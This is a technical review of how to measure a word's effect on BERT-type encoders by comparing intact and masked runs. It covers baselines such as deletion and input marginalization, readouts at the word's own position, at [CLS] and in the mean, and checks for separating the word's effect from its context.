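Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison and added deletion, which Kim and colleagues had left out. Each method did better on the test that removed words in its own way. Input marginalization scored 0.492 against deletion's 0.507 when BERT replaced the words, and deletion scored 0.424 against 0.473 when the words were deleted (lower is better). On measures without this bias, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better, and deletion agreed more closely with the words that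 human annotators had highlighted.

Pham and colleagues trace much of the problem to predictable words. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, then 81 percent of the average is the intact output, so on a probability scale the word's effect can't exceed 0.19. "Hot" in the balloon sentence scored near zero, and still did after they randomized the classifier's last layer three times, so we can't learn much about the classifier from that score.

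This objection is weaker for vectors. The factor 1 − p(w | c) shortens the difference vector without changing its direction, so the direction still shows how "hot" differs from its alternatives. Scaling all the vectors to the same length removes the factor. But when p is 0.9997, the alternatives are words like "compressed" and "open", to which BERT assigns almost no probability in that position. Rounding error can also easily obscure a very small difference.

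Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, independently derived almost the same formula but estimated the average by sampling 100 words per slot from BERT. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only their two sampling-based measures gave "forced" a high score. Replacing "forced" with many of the sampled words, such as "warm" and "beautiful", turned the prediction positive, an effect that deleting it did not reveal.

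Harbecke and Alt compared the scores with those from deletion, using RoBERTa classifiers. The average correlation within a sentence was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for grammaticality. The unknown token gave slightly lower correlations. These results show that the choice of baseline can change the answer substantially, especially for grammaticality, though Harbecke and Alt don't claim that they show which method is right.

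Their second measure is the standard deviation of the output across the sampled words, which measures how much the slot matters regardless of the original word. The counterpart for hidden states would be the spread of h(x[i←v], p, l) over likely words v. A long difference vector means more in a slot where likely words produce similar states than in one where they produce widely different states.

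### Zeroing the word inside attention

Value Zeroing leaves the input unchanged and zeroes a word's value vector inside attention, keeping the attention weights fixed. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* then measures the cosine distance between another token's new output state and its original one. Subtracting one state from the other instead would give a vector comparable to the sentence readout, for one layer at a time.

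*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested the score on 2,138 sentences in which one cue word determines the form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for instance, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Value Zeroing gave cue words more weight than the competing methods did. Across the layers of pretrained BERT, the cue words' scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how well a probe could distinguish singular from plural using the masked word's state.

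A third test compared the scores with the drop in the correct word's probability after replacing each context word with the unknown token. The correlation was 0.26 for pretrained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning, which is low but higher than for any other method tested. The test also relies on removing input tokens, which the same paper calls unreliable for studying how context mixes. The scores and the probability drops seem to measure rather different things.

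*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used Value Zeroing, again to trace what context words contribute to a target word. Value Zeroing can't replace the masked run at the target word's own position, because the word's earlier vector bypasses attention and goes straight into the layer's output.

### Are masked inputs unnatural?

Critics of masking and deletion argue that the altered text is so unlikely that the network's output on it means little. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but classifies "It's a" as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then change the classifier's output a lot, while deleting words from a negative review would not change it at all, whether or not the words express sentiment.

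Hase and colleagues make a more careful version of the objection. They accept that, for a given trained network, the change in input caused the change in output, since nothing else changed. But they worry that the network's response to an input unlike any in training depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, and nothing in the fine-tuning data determines the classifier's output for that input. Every word's score therefore includes this arbitrary output.

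The usual defense of the mask token is that BERT-type models were trained on it. Hase and colleagues' own comparison offers some support. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random from the inputs of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. Using the mask token or blocking attention to the removed tokens reduced accuracy the least. Using a zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token, and averaging over BERT's replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural an input is, because replacing "great" with "terrible" gives natural text but should change the label.

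Removing a single word is also a much milder change than removing many. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while deleting about half of the tokens lowered it by 16 to 26 points.

The reply is weakest for fine-tuned models, which have usually seen no mask tokens since pretraining. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked every token in the inputs of fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. A classifier that can use only the length of the text should still do at least as well as always choosing the most frequent label, but these did worse. A statistical test on their internal states also flagged masked inputs as unlike the training data. One exception was a dataset with few training examples, perhaps because fine-tuning on it had not fully undone what the model learned about the mask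 token in pretraining.

They propose including masking in fine-tuning. Half of each batch stays intact, and the other half has a random share of its tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on intact inputs, and masked inputs then passed the test in almost every case. Hase and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar scheme, which improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points but lowered accuracy on intact ones by an average of 0.7 points. Fine-tuning with masking produces a different encoder, so it can help someone who plans to train a model before computing difference vectors, but not someone who wants to study an existing model.

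Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the same principle into pretraining. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text with anywhere from none to all of its tokens masked. They argue that this teaches the network to represent "no information at this position", and that masking a token is therefore a valid way to measure its effect, because the model was trained on inputs masked in this way. They reject zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks as baselines for models without such training.

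Pretrained BERT partly meets this condition. Its training inputs regularly contained mask tokens, but always at about the same rate, so a sentence with most of its words masked is unlike them. The intact sentence is unusual too, because a training sequence of 128 tokens contained about 15 mask tokens, and one with none would have been extremely rare. An input with one mask token is, if anything, slightly closer to BERT's training than the intact sentence. Unnaturalness is therefore a minor concern when one word is masked in a pretrained encoder.

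But a familiar baseline can still contain information. "No information at this position" describes only the network's input. Both BERT and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' model are trained to predict the missing word from the rest of the text, so the masked position gathers information from that text. More training on masks improves the prediction, and so makes the masked state depend more closely on context.

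## How does the difference at the word's own position differ from the difference at [CLS]?

At the target word's own position, one run has the word and the other has the mask token. At [CLS], both runs have the same token, and only its context differs. The difference at the word's position therefore shows how the encoder represents the word in this sentence, relative to what it predicted for the masked slot. The difference at [CLS] shows how the word changes a vector that people use as a summary of the whole input. A word's difference vector can be long at one position and short at the other.

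### How the word reaches each position

The word can affect [CLS] only through attention. In the first layer this effect is direct, as in the three-token example. From layer 2 on, it can also be indirect, through other tokens that attended to the word earlier. If the attention heads give the word's position little weight, the difference at [CLS] stays small, however unusual the word is. The difference at the word's own position depends less on attention, because the vector there carries over from layer to layer.

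The hidden state at the word's own position contains much of the word's meaning in context. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, ran BERT on 500,000 sentences from books and found the hidden states nearest to that of "bank" in two test sentences. For "he went to a bank to get more money", the six nearest all came from sentences about financial banks. For "she swam close to the bank of the river", they all came from sentences about the edges of rivers, streams and canals. Subtracting the masked embedding may remove some of this information, because BERT can probably predict the riverside sense from the rest of the sentence.

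The same state also reflects other words. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, studied the final state of "is" or "are" in generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly". They measured how different these states were between sentences, then checked how well the pattern matched distances between older, context-free word vectors for the verb and one noun. The correlation was 0.524 when the noun was the subject ("doctors"), 0.478 when it was the nearer noun ("cars"), and 0.440 when it was a noun from outside the sentence. (The last figure is high because all three comparisons included the verb itself.)

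Masking "doctors" should therefore change the state at "are", but the differences at "doctors" and at [CLS] would not show this directly. To study how a subject affects its verb, one would mask the subject and read the difference vector at the verb.

### What training asked of [CLS]

BERT's final [CLS] state was trained on next-sentence prediction, the task of judging whether a text segment really followed another or was picked at random. Words that reveal the topic should matter more for this task than a word like "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. When the input is a single sentence, there is no second segment to judge, so the final [CLS] state has no trained purpose.

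RoBERTa's training omits next-sentence prediction, so it does not require the final [CLS] state to hold information about the sentence. Training can still shape [CLS] in the lower layers, where other positions can attend to it and use its contents to predict missing words. In an encoder without fine-tuning, masking a word causes any difference that appears at the final [CLS] state, but training did little to make that difference reflect the word's importance.

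RoBERTa's [CLS] states are also very similar to each other. *BERT-JEPA* (Gillin, Lalani et al., 2026) found high cosine similarities between the [CLS] states of sentence pairs in both RoBERTa and its multilingual version, XLM-RoBERTa, whether or not the sentences had related meanings. A large component common to all inputs would produce this pattern, and subtraction would remove that component.

However, Gillin and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. A single direction held 47 percent of the variance in RoBERTa and 78 percent in XLM-RoBERTa. Since this analysis normally subtracts the mean first, a component shared by all the states can't explain the result. If masking a word moves [CLS] mainly along this one direction, the difference vectors of unrelated words will point in the same or opposite directions, and their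 cosines will need correcting before they are informative. The problem may be smaller within English, because the plots of the [CLS] states grouped sentences by language, so part of the dominant direction may separate languages.

Even without fine-tuning, BERT's [CLS] state contains information about the sentence, at least in the middle layers. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four grammatical constructions, including those of "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". The [CLS] states of the four groups overlapped in layers 1 and 2, separated from layer 3, and were most distinct in layers 4 and 5. After layer 2, a linear classifier could also identify the construction from the state of [CLS], the verb or the object.

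This suggests reading [CLS] in the middle layers of an untuned BERT as well as at the top. It doesn't show that [CLS] represents the construction itself. The most compact and isolated cluster belonged to the "fought his way" pattern, and every sentence in that group contains "way", so the cluster could reflect the presence of that one word. Masking "way" and checking whether the [CLS] state leaves the cluster could help to test this.

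### Which words [CLS] reflects

Lepori and McCoy compared [CLS] states the same way they had compared verbs. They generated four types of sentence, with ten possible words in each slot. They then correlated the distances between [CLS] states with the distances between the context-free vectors of one content word at a time.

| Example | Verb | Subject | Object | Subject's adjective | Object's adjective |
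| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The painter swims. | 0.221 | 0.104 | | | |
| The happy politician talks. | 0.218 | 0.113 | | 0.148 | |
| The person moves a lamp. | 0.301 | 0.113 | 0.185 | | |
| A scary lawyer likes the red chair. | 0.313 | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.055 |

The verb had the highest correlation in all four types. Lepori and McCoy point out that this fits dependency grammar, which treats the main verb as the head of the sentence. They have no explanation for why the object had a higher correlation than the subject.

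These results suggest that replacing one verb with another moves [CLS] more systematically than replacing one subject with another. It's less clear what they imply for masking. The method only detects differences between verbs, so if every verb shifted [CLS] by the same large vector relative to the mask token, the correlation wouldn't reflect it. A word could also have a large effect on [CLS] that doesn't match distances between context-free vectors. Even the verb's correlations are low, so such effects could be substantial.

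### How far a change spreads

The difference between the two readouts also depends on how much of a word's effect spreads to other positions. Three studies changed one or two words in BERT's input and tracked the effect across positions or layers. None used the mask token, so their results are only a guide to what masking would do.

Schmidt and Hofmann took 64,000 sequences of 14 tokens from books and replaced one token in each with a random word, drawn according to word frequency. They then measured how far the vector at every position moved. The effect was substantial across about seven words. Changes to the last word before the final punctuation mark spread more widely, and changes to the first two positions strongly affected the last token. Schmidt and Hofmann attribute the effect on the last token to dialogue, where an opening quotation mark makes a closing one likely.

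Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, found a more local effect when they swapped two adjacent words. They compared how much each token drew from every other token through attention before and after the swap. The change was mostly at the two swapped words and spread slightly to other tokens in higher layers. A swap keeps the same words in the sentence, so it probably disturbs other positions less than a random replacement does.

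They also swapped the order of clauses, turning "the glass broke and i cut myself" into "i cut myself and the glass broke". The state of the conjunction, "and" or "but", changed considerably, while the states of the other words hardly changed. An edit can thus have its main effect at a word that is the same in both inputs, so neither the word-position readout nor [CLS] would be the obvious place to look for it.

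Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, tracked very small input changes through the layers of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They replaced a token with the one whose vector was most similar, and for each of 500 reviews they followed the five replacements that changed the input vectors least. The distance between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth until the last layer, where it fell. They attribute the fall to fine-tuning. These are raw distances, so part of the growth could come from hidden states being longer in some layers than in others. The same problem affects any comparison of difference vectors' lengths between layers, unless the lengths are first divided by the typical distance between hidden states in each layer.

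Conti and colleagues also looked for the vocabulary entry whose token vector was closest to a fine-tuned model's hidden state for "ashamed" in one review. Through layer 9, the closest entry was "ashamed" itself. In layer 10 it was the separator token, and by layer 12 the five closest entries included "2005" and "courses". This makes sense if the classifier takes only the final [CLS] state as its input, because fine-tuning then does nothing to keep the other final states close to their words. One example isn't much evidence, but the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier looks like a poor place to measure the difference at the word's own position.

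### Averaging over all positions

The other common sentence vector is the mean of all token states. For an input of n tokens, its difference vector has two parts:

(1/n) d(x, i, i, l) + (1/n) Σ d(x, i, p, l)

The first part is the word-position readout divided by n. The second sums the changes at every other position p, also divided by n.

Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and masking one word changes the state at its own position by a vector of length 10. That change alone moves the mean by 0.5. If each of the other 19 states changes by 0.5 in the same direction, together they add 0.475, almost as much as the change at the word's position. If their changes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add about 0.11. Averaging therefore shrinks a large change at one position much more than small changes that are consistent across positions.

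If a change reaches about seven words regardless of the length of the text, doubling the length roughly halves the difference in the mean. Multiplying that difference by n, the number of positions, corrects for this and gives the sum of the changes at all positions. The [CLS] difference also tends to shrink in longer inputs, but it has no equally simple correction.

The mean includes the target word's own position, so it will partly agree with the word-position readout automatically. To measure the word's effect on the rest of the sentence, one can leave that position out of the mean in both runs. It also helps to state whether the mean includes [CLS] and the separator. Mohebbi and colleagues leave out only [CLS], while others leave out both. In Mohebbi and colleagues' tests, the separator and the final period retained information about position in the higher layers, so including the separator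 adds positional information to the mean.

Without fine-tuning, the mean is usually a better sentence vector than [CLS]. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) compared the mean with [CLS], the separator's state and the largest value in each coordinate, and the mean did best in every category of task. Mohebbi and colleagues found that the mean matched or beat [CLS] in most layers. Fine-tuning can nearly close the gap. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) trained BERT to produce sentence vectors and tested them on sentence similarity. The mean scored 80.78 against 79.80 for [CLS] with one training method, and 87.44 against 86.62 with another.

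*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) found that averaged vectors varied very little between texts, probably because the texts share many tokens, and used [CLS] instead. Shared tokens are less of a problem for subtraction, since they are the same in both runs and only the changes in their states remain.

Averaging can also dilute a strong local signal. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested ways of detecting whether a text contained a given concept, using a large language model rather than a BERT-type encoder. On one text dataset, detection from the few most strongly activated tokens had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.64, against 0.55 for a [CLS]-type vector and 0.51 for the mean. If the same is true of difference vectors, the length of the change at each position would be worth keeping alongside the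 average.

### Do [CLS] and the mean contain the same information?

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared the [CLS] state with the mean on 1,000 English sentences in four encoders: multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. (Electra learns to spot replaced tokens instead of predicting masked ones.) The [CLS] state was nearly at right angles to the mean in DeBERTa and Electra, but close to it in XLM-RoBERTa.

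Nastase and Merlo's other tests suggest that [CLS] and the mean hold similar information in Electra and different information in XLM-RoBERTa, rather than the reverse. Across 216 linguistic tasks, probes on Electra's two vectors had similar average accuracy, whereas probes on XLM-RoBERTa's two vectors performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo also trained a system to recognize the phrase structure of sentences from one kind of vector and tested it on the other. They conclude that Electra encodes this structure in the same way in both.

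A low cosine between a word's difference at [CLS] and its difference in the mean would therefore be weak evidence about whether the readouts agree. The vectors may not even remain at right angles after subtraction. If every [CLS] state contains a large constant vector that the other positions lack, that vector could produce the low cosine before subtraction, but it cancels when the masked run is subtracted from the intact one.

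A better comparison measures the distances between the difference vectors of many words at [CLS], does the same for the mean or the word's own position, and correlates the two sets of distances. This is Lepori and McCoy's method applied to difference vectors. It doesn't require the readouts to share directions or even to have the same number of coordinates.

### The omission score

An early measure of a word's effect on a sentence vector predates BERT. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, defined the omission score of word i in sentence S as

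omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h(S), h(S∖i))

where h(S) is the network's state at the end of the sentence and S∖i is the sentence with the word deleted. A score of zero means that the direction of the sentence vector did not change.

"Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks" compares a network trained to predict a photograph's features from its caption with networks trained to predict the next word. It scores each word by how much deleting it changes the network's representation of the whole sentence. In "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the photo network had high scores for "baby" and "bed". Deleting "baby" changed the best-matching photograph from a baby on a bed with a laptop to a man lying on a bed. Over thousands of captions, nouns had the highest scores in the photo network, while scores in the next-word networks were more even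 across parts of speech.

The same word could also score very differently in different sentences. In the photo network, "baby" and several other nouns scored high as the subject of a sentence but low as the second of two items joined by "and", as in "A cow and its baby eating grass". So the score depended on more than the word's identity, as one would hope from a sentence readout.

The scores also depended on where Kádár and colleagues read the vector. In the two next-word networks, word identity alone explained about 36 percent of the variance in the scores. Adding the word's place in the sentence raised this to 59 percent in one network and 70 percent in the other. These networks process words in order, and the last few words matter most for predicting the next one, so late words had a larger effect on the final state. BERT has no built-in bias toward late words, but the choice of which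 vector to read can introduce other biases.

### What one number loses

Kádár and colleagues also tested a network that just adds up the word vectors, so deleting "baby" from any caption gives the same difference vector. Yet word identity explained only 65 percent of the variance in this network's omission scores. Some of the remainder comes from words that the regression had not seen before, but some must come from the cosine used to compute the score, which varies with the rest of the sentence even when the word's contribution doesn't.

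The reason is clear from an approximation. For a small difference vector d,

1 − cos ≈ |d⊥|² / (2|h|²)

where h is the intact sentence vector and d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to it. The score drops the part of d that runs along h, and it drops the direction of the rest. It also depends on the length of h, so a large component shared by all sentences, as RoBERTa's [CLS] states seem to have, pushes every word's score toward zero. Because the length of d is squared, halving the difference vector cuts the score to a quarter.

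Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use a modern version of the score to detect texts altered to fool a classifier. They mask one word at a time in RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers and compute the cosine distance between the averaged final states with and without the mask. The mean distance was 0.014 for ordinary texts and 0.028 for altered ones. These distances correspond to angles of 9.6 and 13.6 degrees, so the angle is only 1.4 times as large for altered texts, although the distance is twice as large.

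These averages cover up to 20 words per text, chosen because they seemed important to the classifier. When Tuck and Verma masked randomly chosen words instead, the averages were almost the same, at 0.013 and 0.026. They conclude that the instability is a property of the altered text and doesn't depend on how one picks the words. That is good for detecting attacks, but it makes a high score weak evidence about the particular word that was masked.

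There is some evidence that the direction of the difference contains information that a single score would leave out. Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, collected pairs of sentences that differed by one small edit, such as a changed noun or an added adjective. They found that the difference between the two sentence vectors reflected the type of edit for some, but not all, ways of computing the vectors.

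### Choosing a readout

| Question | Where to read the difference |
| --- | --- |
| Which sense or grammatical form does the encoder assign to this word here? | The word's own position |
| How does this word affect another word, such as its verb? | The other word's position |
| How does this word change the representation of the rest of the sentence? | The mean, leaving out the word's own position |
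| Why did a fine-tuned classifier choose this label? | The vector that the classifier uses, often the final [CLS] state |
| How does this word affect search results or similarity scores? | The sentence vector that the application uses |

The last two questions have to be answered with the encoder in use. *Ditto* (2023) applied Perturbed Masking to BERT and Sentence-BERT and found different patterns of influence between words, so a sentence readout from one can't be substituted for a readout from the other. With an untuned encoder, the mean is the safer default for a sentence readout. If [CLS] itself is of interest, it makes sense to look at several layers.

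A word can have a long difference vector at its own position but a short one at [CLS] for several reasons. The most obvious is that the encoder distinguishes the word from its likely alternatives, but the word has little effect on the summary. Alternatively, another word may supply the same information, as "are" does for the plural of "keys", or the [CLS] state may be a poor summary, which is a concern with RoBERTa. The difference in the mean over the other positions helps to separate these cases. If the other words' states changed a lot and [CLS] didn't, the word affected the rest of the sentence but the [CLS] state didn't capture that effect.

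The opposite pattern, a short difference at the word's position and a long one at [CLS], is more surprising, but a predictable word could produce it. In the lower layers, the masked slot doesn't yet contain a good prediction, so the other positions receive different information in the two runs. By the upper layers, the vector at the masked slot has become similar to the actual word's vector, but the earlier effect on the other positions may remain. Measuring both differences at every layer would show whether this happened. If it did, the word-position difference should start out long and shrink while the [CLS] difference grows.

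If the two differences give the same results about which words are similar or which matter most, those results are less likely to be specific to one position. They don't confirm each other independently, though, because both come from the same two runs. For instance, if the masked input still contains a piece of the target word, both differences will understate the word's effect.

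## How can one check that the vector reflects the word and not its context?

A single difference vector can't separate the word's effect from its interaction with the sentence, so a test needs many words, each placed in the same set of many frames. For example, we could put 100 adjectives into 100 frames like "The soup was ___". This takes 10,000 runs on intact sentences but only 100 on masked ones, because all one-token words share the same masked input within a frame. Each position and layer then has a grid of 10,000 difference vectors.

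The grid allows several checks. Difference vectors can pass any one of them for the wrong reason, so it's best to run them together.

| Check | Pass condition | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | One word's vectors from different frames are closer together than different words' vectors from one frame | Which property of the word brings them together |
| Shares of variance | The frame's share is small, and the word's share is much larger than the interaction's | Whether the word's share reflects meaning or only identity |
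| Word probe | A probe recognizes the word in frames held out of its training | How much context is present as well |
| Frame probe | A probe can't recognize the frame from words held out of its training | Frames that change each word differently |
| Shuffled labels | The real result beats nearly all results with shuffled labels | Anything that goes along with the true labels, such as word frequency |
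| Untrained encoder | The trained encoder does better at relations between words, such as synonymy | Consistency across frames, which needs no training |
| Raw hidden states | The difference vectors do better on the same check | Whether another baseline would do better still |

### A worked example

The first row below gives invented values of one hidden-state coordinate for "warm" and "cold" in frames A and B. The other rows show the results of subtracting either of two possible pairs of masked states. The last three columns show how the squared variation splits among the word, the frame and their interaction.

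| | "warm" in A | "warm" in B | "cold" in A | "cold" in B | Word | Frame | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw state | 14 | −8 | 6 | −12 | 8% | 91% | 1% |
| Minus masked states of 10 and −10 | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Minus masked states of 12 and −12 | 2 | 4 | −6 | 0 | 64% | 29% | 7% |

In the first row, the squares of the four values sum to 440. The averages for the two words are 3 and −3, which account for 4 × 9 = 36 of this. The averages for the two frames are 10 and −10, which account for 4 × 100 = 400. The interaction accounts for the remaining 4.

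Masked states of 10 and −10 equal the frame averages, so subtracting them removes the frame effect completely. In the last row, the masked states are more extreme than the averages, which could happen if the mask token's state reflects what the context predicts more fully than a real word's state does. The subtraction then overcorrects, so frame A, which had the higher values before, now has the lower ones.

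The word effect (36) and the interaction (4) are the same in all three rows, because subtracting the same masked state from every word in a frame can only change the frame effect. As the frame's share disappears, the word's share rises from 8 to 90 percent and the interaction's share rises tenfold. Yan and colleagues use the interaction's share of this variance to judge whether two factors are additive. By that measure, this coordinate would look less additive after subtraction, although the interaction hasn't changed. The ratio of word to interaction, here 9 to 1, is a better measure of how far the word's effect depends on context.

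The similarity check gives a similar result. In the raw states, the same word is on average 20 apart between frames, while the two words are on average only 6 apart within a frame, so the check fails. Subtracting 10 and −10 reduces the same-word distance to 2, and subtracting 12 and −12 reduces it to 4. Both are below the distance between the two words, which stays at 6.

In the grid, one could remove the frame effect without a masked run by subtracting each frame's average over the words. The masked run is useful in ordinary text, where words rarely share frames. Suppose we had only "cold" in frame A, with a raw value of 6, and "warm" in frame B, with a raw value of −8. "Cold" would be 14 above "warm", although "warm" is 6 higher on average. Subtracting 10 and −10 gives −4 and 2, which restores the correct gap of 6. Subtracting 12 and −12 gives −6 and 4, which puts "warm" higher but makes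 the gap 10. We can therefore use the grid to measure how well the masked state approximates the frame's average at a given layer, before relying on it in sentences where that average is unknown.

### How large is the word's share in real models?

The arithmetic is the same for full vectors, with squared lengths in place of squared numbers. But the frames are only a sample, so a word's average over them still includes some of its interactions with particular frames. This makes the word effect look larger than it would be over all possible frames.

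*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) handles this kind of error by splitting the observations into halves, estimating each effect separately in both halves, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Errors specific to one half then cancel on average. In the example above, each word lies 4 from the average of frame A and 2 from the average of frame B. The product is 8, slightly less than the 9 from squaring the average effect of 3.

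Houghton and colleagues tested the correction on artificial vectors with known components. When the interaction's true share was 0.10, the estimate was also 0.10, even with context noise fifty times as large as the variance between words and classes. In about 6 percent of runs with no interaction, the method falsely detected one.

They then applied it to six left-to-right language models, three from OPT-BabyLM (125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and three from Pythia (160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion). This time they crossed words with grammatical classes in ordinary sentences, instead of with frames. One set had 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and the other had 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each hidden state then had a part for the word, one for the class, one for the combination (whatever is special about "walk" as a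 verb) and a remainder specific to the sentence.

| Part of a token's hidden state, deepest layer | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Word | 19–38% |
| Class | 1–3% |
| Word and class together | 2–8% |
| Specific to the context | 56–72% |

More than half of the variation was thus specific to the context, and a masked run would have to reproduce that part for the subtraction to work well. The figures don't carry over directly to BERT, which reads in both directions, so context could account for an even larger share there. The combination of word and class was almost absent at the input and grew with depth, so difference vectors from upper layers are probably harder to treat as properties of the word alone.

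Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, computed about 12 million hidden states from book sentences, using two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and the left-to-right model GPT-2. They compared how far a token's states spread around their own average with how far apart the averages of different tokens are. In all six models, the spread around a token's own average made up a growing share of the variance in deeper layers.

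A network can represent a small interaction even when the language has none. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class effects simply added up. The networks with nonlinear units still represented a measurable interaction in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks. Still, finding some interaction in BERT isn't enough to conclude that the word's meaning changes with its context.

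Houghton and colleagues also tested how much of the interaction came from context alone. They trained a linear map to predict each hidden state from the one before it, leaving out the words under study. At the deepest layer, the map's predictions accounted for only 8 to 21 percent of the interaction.

A similar check for BERT would fit a map that predicts the difference vector from the masked state alone, then test it on words not used in the fitting. In the last row of the "warm" and "cold" table, the average difference is −2 where the masked state is 12, and 2 where it is −12, so the best prediction is −1/6 of the masked state. This suggests subtracting only five sixths of the masked state, which would remove 10 and −10, exactly the frame averages. With full vectors, a fitted linear map could replace the factor of five sixths, though a map flexible enough to fit the training words perfectly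 might also remove some of those words' own contribution.

### Probes for the word and the frame

A probe trained to identify words in some frames should also identify the same words in other frames. A probe trained to identify frames should be tested on the same frames filled with words that were not in its training data. With 100 frames, chance accuracy is 1 percent, so if the frame probe scores well above that on difference vectors, the subtraction has not removed all of the context.

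Near-chance accuracy from a probe trained to predict the frame is weaker evidence that the vector reflects the word and not its context. A frame can change each word's vector differently, and these interactions average to zero across the words in the frame, so a linear probe has no consistent shift to learn from. A nonlinear probe can detect some of these changes.

A classifier can only choose among the words it was trained on, so testing on new words requires a different probe, such as one that predicts the word's input vector and finds the nearest match. Brunner, Liu and colleagues did this for BERT-base in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), using 21,723 tokens from a paraphrase dataset. At each layer, they trained a map from hidden states to input vectors, and counted a prediction as correct if the nearest input vector in the same text belonged to the right token. A linear map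 still recovered 93 percent of tokens from the last layer.

This test was fairly easy. The inputs had 58 tokens on average, so the right token had to be picked from a few dozen candidates instead of the 30,000 in the vocabulary. Brunner and colleagues kept the training and test sentences separate, but the same words could occur in both. The input vectors also included the position vector, which could help to identify a token within its text. The researchers doubt that position explains much of the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards most positional information after layer 3. A stricter test would hold out words as well as sentences and search the whole vocabulary for the token vector without its position vector.

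Even so, the result suggests that a word probe will do well on the raw states, which leaves little room for the subtraction to improve on them. Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to a hidden state. The median contribution of the token at the same position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more in 30 percent of cases. A hidden state can therefore identify its word almost perfectly while most of its content comes from elsewhere. For checking the subtraction, the frame probe is the more informative of the two. (Whether BERT uses the information that a probe finds is a separate question.)

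It's also best to train a new probe for each layer. When Brunner and colleagues trained a probe on layer 1 and tested it on layers 11 and 12, it recovered less than 70 percent of tokens, so BERT seems to store a word's identity differently at different depths.

### Shuffled labels and untrained encoders

With thousands of vectors of 768 numbers each, some structure will appear by chance. To find out how much, one can shuffle the word labels within each frame and repeat the whole analysis, say a thousand times. Shuffling within frames preserves the frame effects and breaks only the link between vectors and words.

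Houghton and colleagues used this kind of control when they tested what the combination of word and class contains. They removed the average word effect and the shared class direction, then trained a probe to separate each word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probe was right 90 and 94 percent of the time, compared with 51 and 50 percent when they shuffled the class labels within each word.

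An untrained encoder is a good baseline for properties that only training could add, such as "warm" being closer to "hot" than to "wooden", but a poor one for consistency. A BERT with random weights still adds each token's earlier vector back at every layer, so the word's own position keeps much of its random token vector, and a word probe would probably succeed there. The difference vectors could even be more consistent across frames than in the trained encoder, because random attention does little to adapt a word to its context. Likewise, a difference vector at level 0 is identical in every frame and passes all the consistency checks, yet it contains nothing that BERT's layers computed.

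### Replacing the word

One can test whether the vector reflects the word or its context by changing the word and keeping the rest of the sentence. In *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024) replaced words in English sentences with synonyms, antonyms, more general terms (hypernyms) or random words of the same part of speech. They used a corpus with labeled word senses, so that the synonym for "rock" in "sitting on a rock" would be "stone" and not "music". They then measured the cosine distance between the hidden states of the old and new words at the same position in BERT, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa.

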